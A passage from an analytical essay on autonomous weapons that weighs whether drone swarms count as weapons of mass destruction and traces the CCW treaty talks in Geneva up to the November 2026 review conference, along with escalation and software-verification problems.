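*N* is the number of drones launched, *s* is the share that get past the defences, and *k* is the average number of people killed by each drone that does. If 200 pilots can each fly ten attacks a day, *N* is at most 2,000 a day. Russell's point is that autonomy removes this limit. *N* then depends only on how many drones the attacker can build, transport and launch. Autonomy may have little effect on *s*.

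Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, which move and choose targets by themselves. He argues that a swarm can be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties, and that its software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A farmer may carry a rifle, for example, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn does not apply the label "weapon of mass destruction" to swarms whose targets people choose.

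Kallenborn and Russell partly disagree about why these weapons are so dangerous. Kallenborn's second reason is that they can't tell people apart, though he accepts that better software would weaken this argument. The same improvements would make Russell's worst case, killing by age or ethnicity, more feasible, so his concern seems more likely to remain valid as AI improves.

### Swarms and drones launched together

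Kallenborn defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate with each other and change their behaviour as a result. If people direct all the drones, or program their routes beforehand, he calls them "drones en masse". By this definition, Russia's night attacks on Ukrainian cities have mostly used drones en masse rather than swarms, even when hundreds of drones took part.

Coordination lets an attacker destroy more targets with the same number of drones. Suppose 100 drones attack 100 trucks, and each destroys the truck it picks. If the drones coordinate so that each picks a different truck, they destroy all 100. If each picks at random, several drones hit some trucks and none hit others, so they destroy 63 trucks on average. Destroying 99 trucks on average would take about 460 uncoordinated drones.

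A swarm's communication is also a weakness. *Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes how jamming could "collapse" a swarm into separate drones. In the example, this would save only 37 of the 100 trucks, so jamming the links between drones is only a partial defence against a very large attack.

There is little evidence of large coordinated swarms in combat. The US Defense Department has tested a swarm of 103 unarmed microdrones. Kallenborn also cites light shows with 1,000 or more drones, but these generally follow preplanned routes, so they are better evidence for mass drone use than for swarms. *Swarming Drones* dates the first combat use of a swarm to Israel in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used coordinating software in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones at a time. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the tens of thousands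 of drones at the front in Ukraine did not really cooperate.

However, drones could cause mass harm without being a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. Russell's argument requires only drones that can find people without a pilot, even if they don't coordinate with each other.

### Defences, logistics and cost

Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Scharre replied that the technology was feasible but that the film's other assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) lists those assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade versions from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large-scale attacks. Scharre pointed out that even chicken wire could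 stop the drones in the film.

The war in Ukraine supports his point about defences. On the night of 6 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and 13 missiles. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of the drones, or 92%. The attack killed at least four people, about one for every 200 drones. At that rate, killing 1,000 people would take about 200,000 drones. Both armies have also hung nets over roads near the front, a more elaborate version of the chicken wire.

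But these figures could make mass drone attacks look less dangerous than they are. Russia aims many of its long-range drones at power stations and factories and mixes in decoys without warheads, whereas Russell's drones would hunt people. The nearest real equivalent is the short-range FPV drone, whose pilot can chase one person down a street. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon.

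A high interception rate may also fall as attacks grow. The table compares a defence that always stops 92% of drones with one that can stop at most 750 a night because it runs out of ammunition or crews.

| Drones launched | Get through if defences stop 92% | Get through if defences stop at most 750 |
|---|---|---|
| 810 | 65 | 60 |
| 1,620 | 130 | 870 |
| 8,100 | 648 | 7,350 |

The two defences look almost the same on the first night, so past interception rates are weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a much larger attack. Real defences probably fall between the two.

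Cost determines how many drones a defender can afford to stop. Scharre warned in 2015 against using million-dollar missiles to shoot down thousand-dollar drones, and suggested lasers, guns and other drones instead. *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) compares about $35,000 worth of drones with $7 billion worth of Russian aircraft in the June 2025 raid. The $7 billion figure is probably much too high, given how few aircraft outside analysts could confirm as destroyed, and the $35,000 figure leaves out the cost of the long smuggling operation that got the drones near their targets.

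In a 2018 response to Scharre, quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and his co-authors argued that an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power from states to groups that treaties do not constrain. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre expected such groups to launch larger and more autonomous attacks, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". He cited an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, all of which Russia said it had stopped.

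Scharre's reply is convincing about terrorist groups, at least for now, but less so about states. Ukraine already makes drones by the million, so a large country could build as many as Russell imagines. It would still have to get them close to a city, and a country able to do this could usually kill as many people with ordinary bombs. But autonomous drones might let it choose victims by age or ethnicity and carry out the attack with fewer willing participants. Scharre raised a related worry on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own citizens and autonomous weapons could remove this check on dictators.

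### Whether the 1948 definition fits

The UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction covers future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to atomic bombs or the other weapons it lists. No drone attack has come close to Hiroshima, where the bomb killed at least 70,000 civilians. But some of the other listed weapons can do far less damage. Kallenborn notes that assassins have used the toxin ricin to kill one person at a time, and he argues that a handgun would also qualify if that were the standard.

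A single small drone is not a weapon of mass destruction, so the argument works only if thousands of them count together as one weapon. One reason to doubt that they do is that the commission that wrote the definition in 1948 did not list incendiary bombs. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers had dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people in one night.

Russell could reply that the Tokyo raid needed about 3,000 airmen, whereas a few people could launch an autonomous attack. That difference is important, but the definition of a weapon of mass destruction depends on destructive effect, not the number of attackers. A swarm that could kill tens of thousands of people on one order would have a good claim to the label, but today's drone forces do not.

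### What the label would change

Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have a limited legal effect, because no treaty bans such weapons as a class. Kallenborn points to the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which restrict where countries may place weapons of mass destruction but do not define them. If swarms counted, countries could not station them on the ocean floor or in orbit, but could still build them and use them on land, subject to the ordinary laws of war.

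The political effect could be larger. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17% of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would if the government used chemical weapons against its people. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he suggests that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify intervention, while two drones striking a military base probably would not.

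The label could therefore deter such attacks, but it could also provide a pretext for war. As Kallenborn acknowledges in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, many people associate the term with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by claiming that Iraq had weapons that turned out not to exist. Claims about autonomous swarms could be even harder to check, because autonomy depends mostly on software.

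Governments might also come to consider nuclear weapons a fitting response to a mass drone attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine already lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions for possible nuclear use. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia on some nights without a nuclear response, so evidently the threshold is higher than the wording suggests, or Russia wants to keep it vague.

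Russell discusses banning autonomous weapons below a minimum size and explosive payload, whether or not they are labelled weapons of mass destruction. The ban would be modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A size limit would be easier to check than software, and major powers could keep their larger autonomous weapons. Russell considers the ban better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would press for smaller weapons. It would also not cover large weapons such as a 24-metre torpedo.

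## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework whose restrictions are all in protocols, separate agreements that each cover one kind of weapon, such as landmines or lasers meant to blind people. The newest of its five protocols, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

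### Consensus and the talks since 2014

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. This makes agreement difficult even when each party is unlikely to object. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of at least one objection would be 72%.

Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that it keeps the main military powers involved. India and South Korea both argued along these lines at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A ban that the United States, Russia and China ignored would do little about an arms race between them. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) came from talks outside the CCW, and none of these three countries has joined either treaty.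 In 2025 five European countries announced that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. But the consensus rule also lets the countries that most want the weapons decide how strict the law will be.

The first three years of talks were informal, and the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but Acheson (2021) complained in *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction* that it could not agree on any recommendations in 2021. In 2023, 14 states proposed a draft protocol, and the parties told the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. Automated Decision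 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the number of states in favor of negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft grew from 42 to more than 70 in a year.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The December 2025 version of the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes a two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. It would also ban the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons, but only with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

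The first tier mostly restates existing law, since a weapon that can't comply with humanitarian law is already illegal to use. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) goes further, proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. These weapons could target a tank, but not a farmhouse that soldiers were using.

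The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. France told the preparatory meeting that the text kept both tiers but dropped some details, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission settings. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. The December draft is therefore a better guide to what a treaty might contain than to what states have accepted.

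The agreed definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript, the chair reads it as covering a drone that picks its own targets from a class, such as tanks, though it may not cover a drone sent against a particular formation that its users have identified. The system must also be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". This might exclude a machine that can destroy only other machines, even though the loss of an uncrewed American drone in 2019 nearly led to airstrikes on Iran. The definition may be too broad in other ways. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that it could cover a distant sensor just because its data might help a weapon choose a target.

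### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A group of seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027 after 25 days of negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

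The conference began with Russia blocking the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates then worked informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The table follows the account of the bargaining in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

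| When | What the proposed text asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with weaker alternatives to the key words in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
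| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Jurist reports that the final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write this instrument. States will decide only then whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Guterres urged the conference in a video message to move towards a treaty. He had asked for one by 2026, a deadline states can no longer meet.

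The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than one would expect from the argument over it. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the parties had already told the group in 2021 to "elaborate" possible measures. A single state can block agreement under either word. The new mandate is stronger in one respect, because it calls for an instrument instead of measures or elements of one. But with "prohibitions and restrictions" removed, an instrument containing only advice would also fulfil it.

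### The arguments for and against a treaty

Russia says that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that it has seen no convincing case for new limits. It also argues that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. During the conference, the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

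The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September it said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It asked for more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees the American position at the conference as obstruction. But France, which was open to negotiations, also thought the group had more technical work to do, so the American concern was not just an excuse.

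Seven countries sought a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They and most other governments argued that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law its own way. It thought another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

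Switzerland held the presidency and had to find an outcome everyone could accept. Its foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). But in September the Swiss delegation had said that its aim was a binding instrument and that continuing as before would not match the urgency of the issue.

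The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the September text, though weaker than it should have been, was a good enough basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, and said that delay put civilians at risk. Some of these states may now start talks elsewhere, as governments did for mines and cluster munitions. Rauf expects their decision to depend on what the group achieves by 2028.

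### Draft rules that could limit escalation

The diplomats wrote the December draft mainly to protect civilians, but parts of it could also prevent or limit escalation. The draft says states should limit what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. It also says they should be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

Limiting how long autonomous weapons can operate reduces the risk of mistaken attacks. Suppose 100 armed drones are on patrol, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of attacking something it should not. The chance of at least one such attack is 21% over 24 hours, but 2% if each drone shuts down after two hours. A time limit also makes it less likely that a weapon will still be searching for targets after a ceasefire, as Poseidon might.

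A country could keep its autonomous weapons away from a disputed border or areas that a rival's forces patrol, so that opposing machines would meet less often. But a drone can stay within its permitted area only if it can determine its position, and jamming can prevent that.

In the earlier flash war example, a cap on each response stopped the exchange from growing. The draft limits the number of attacks but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each weapon or to a whole operation. If it applies to each weapon, an army with 1,000 drones could still make 1,000 attacks without human approval.

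The December draft would restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. This should indirectly reduce the risk of escalation, because governments often retaliate when an attack kills their civilians. But an early-warning radar and a nuclear bomber are both military objects, and attacking either could be far more dangerous than hitting a civilian truck. The draft does not forbid autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear forces or the sensors that serve them, as a rule meant to prevent nuclear escalation would.

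The draft would accept weapons that a person can order to stop, as well as weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves. A stop command needs a working radio link, and jamming of such links is a main reason for adding autonomy to weapons in Ukraine. Self-destruction and self-deactivation can work without a link. In an exchange that lasts 40 seconds, however, a person may not notice the problem in time to stop anything, and a two-hour timer would act too late.

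The proposed ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate addresses unpredictability most directly. Its effect depends largely on how strictly states interpret it. As Leys pointed out, nobody can fully test a weapon against an enemy's secret system, so a very strict reading would rule out using autonomous weapons near an enemy's, which few armed forces would accept. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that at talks in January 2026 some participants wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability, and one delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems outright.

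### Speed, arms races and signals

Humanitarian law limits the suffering that war causes, but it does not try to keep wars small. Its rule of proportionality, for example, compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack, regardless of how the attack compares with whatever provoked it. Two automated networks could turn a border incident into a war by destroying each other's missile launchers within minutes, while complying with every rule in the December draft.

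The draft does not set a minimum time for a human decision. Turkey said that its references to control and human judgement do not require constant, direct control of a weapon.

The draft would do little to slow an arms race because it does not limit how many lawful weapons a country may build. It might encourage competition to build more accurate ones. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would do more, but only if the main rivals joined, because they would then have less reason to compete in small anti-personnel drones.

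The draft would help more with misread signals if it required states to share what they learn about accidents. It tells them to investigate possible violations of humanitarian law through internal procedures, but these do not give a rival the evidence it needs to decide quickly whether an attack was deliberate.

Protecting civilians is a good enough reason to have a treaty, even with these gaps. But the gaps mean that governments need other measures to prevent escalation.

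### Measures outside the treaty talks

In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the General Assembly addressed military AI in general. It affirmed that international law applies to these systems at every stage of their life cycle, and it asked for the views that Guterres collected in his 2025 report. The United States voted for the resolution but a year later opposed its successor, which set up the informal talks of June 2026.

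These resolutions cover software that a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out, such as a program that advises a commander. The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these matters are not binding. The June talks did not commit anyone to slowing down their decisions.

American policy is more specific in some ways. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon must finish an attack within the time and area they intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when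 there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking any other country, so the directive gives rivals limited reassurance.

An agreement on incidents could be more useful in a crisis. The model is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for manoeuvres and had officers meet regularly to discuss incidents, but it did not limit the size of either navy. A version for autonomous weapons might require both sides to keep armed drones a minimum distance apart and give notice of areas where air defences are in automatic mode, and might set out how to report a malfunction. Two rivals could sign such an agreement without waiting for the other 126 parties to the CCW.

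A simpler idea is to mark boats with a light or radio signal showing whether they have a crew, a remote operator or neither. A commander would then know whether a boat's sudden turn was likely to be a person's decision. But an attacker could also use the marking to identify boats it can sink without killing anyone. In 2019 Iran chose to shoot down an American drone rather than a crewed aircraft, so a navy might reasonably prefer not to reveal which of its boats have crews.

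A hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The caller also needs to say something the other side can believe. The caller could order similar weapons back to base while investigators look for the fault, and a rival could confirm the weapons' return with its own radar.

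The United States proposed in September that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Brazil submitted a paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, on a technical standard with the same purpose. Such exchanges could help commanders learn what another country's weapons normally do. They are less likely to cover the unusual cases in which a crisis might start, because countries have good reasons to hide their weapons' faults.

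### Verifying software

A drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for an order, and its owner can change that software in minutes. Governments are also reluctant to reveal code that could help a rival evade their weapons. Turkey put on record that the September text does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

Random checks would solve only part of the problem. If a country had secretly altered 1% of its drones, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered drone. But they would also have to recognise the alteration, and the country could install new software the day after they left.

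One reply is that a treaty can be useful without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has none, and armies appear to have largely obeyed it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections either, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers, so states would probably be more tempted to cheat.

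Another reply is to check records of attacks instead of code. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. The state would also store a hash of each record, a short string of characters calculated from the data, in a place where the hash could not be altered later. If somebody questioned an attack, inspectors could examine the record and recalculate its hash, which would differ from the stored one if the record had been changed. This would make it hard to invent a human order afterwards, but it would not prove that the original record was honest or that the state had handed over records of every attack.

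Governments can also choose rules about behaviour that others can see. As Russell suggests, a treaty could limit the size of drones, which inspectors can measure. A rival's radar can show whether armed drones keep an agreed distance, whether a person or a computer is steering them. Each side could check compliance with such rules every day without seeing the other's code, though the checks would not reveal whether a person approved an attack.
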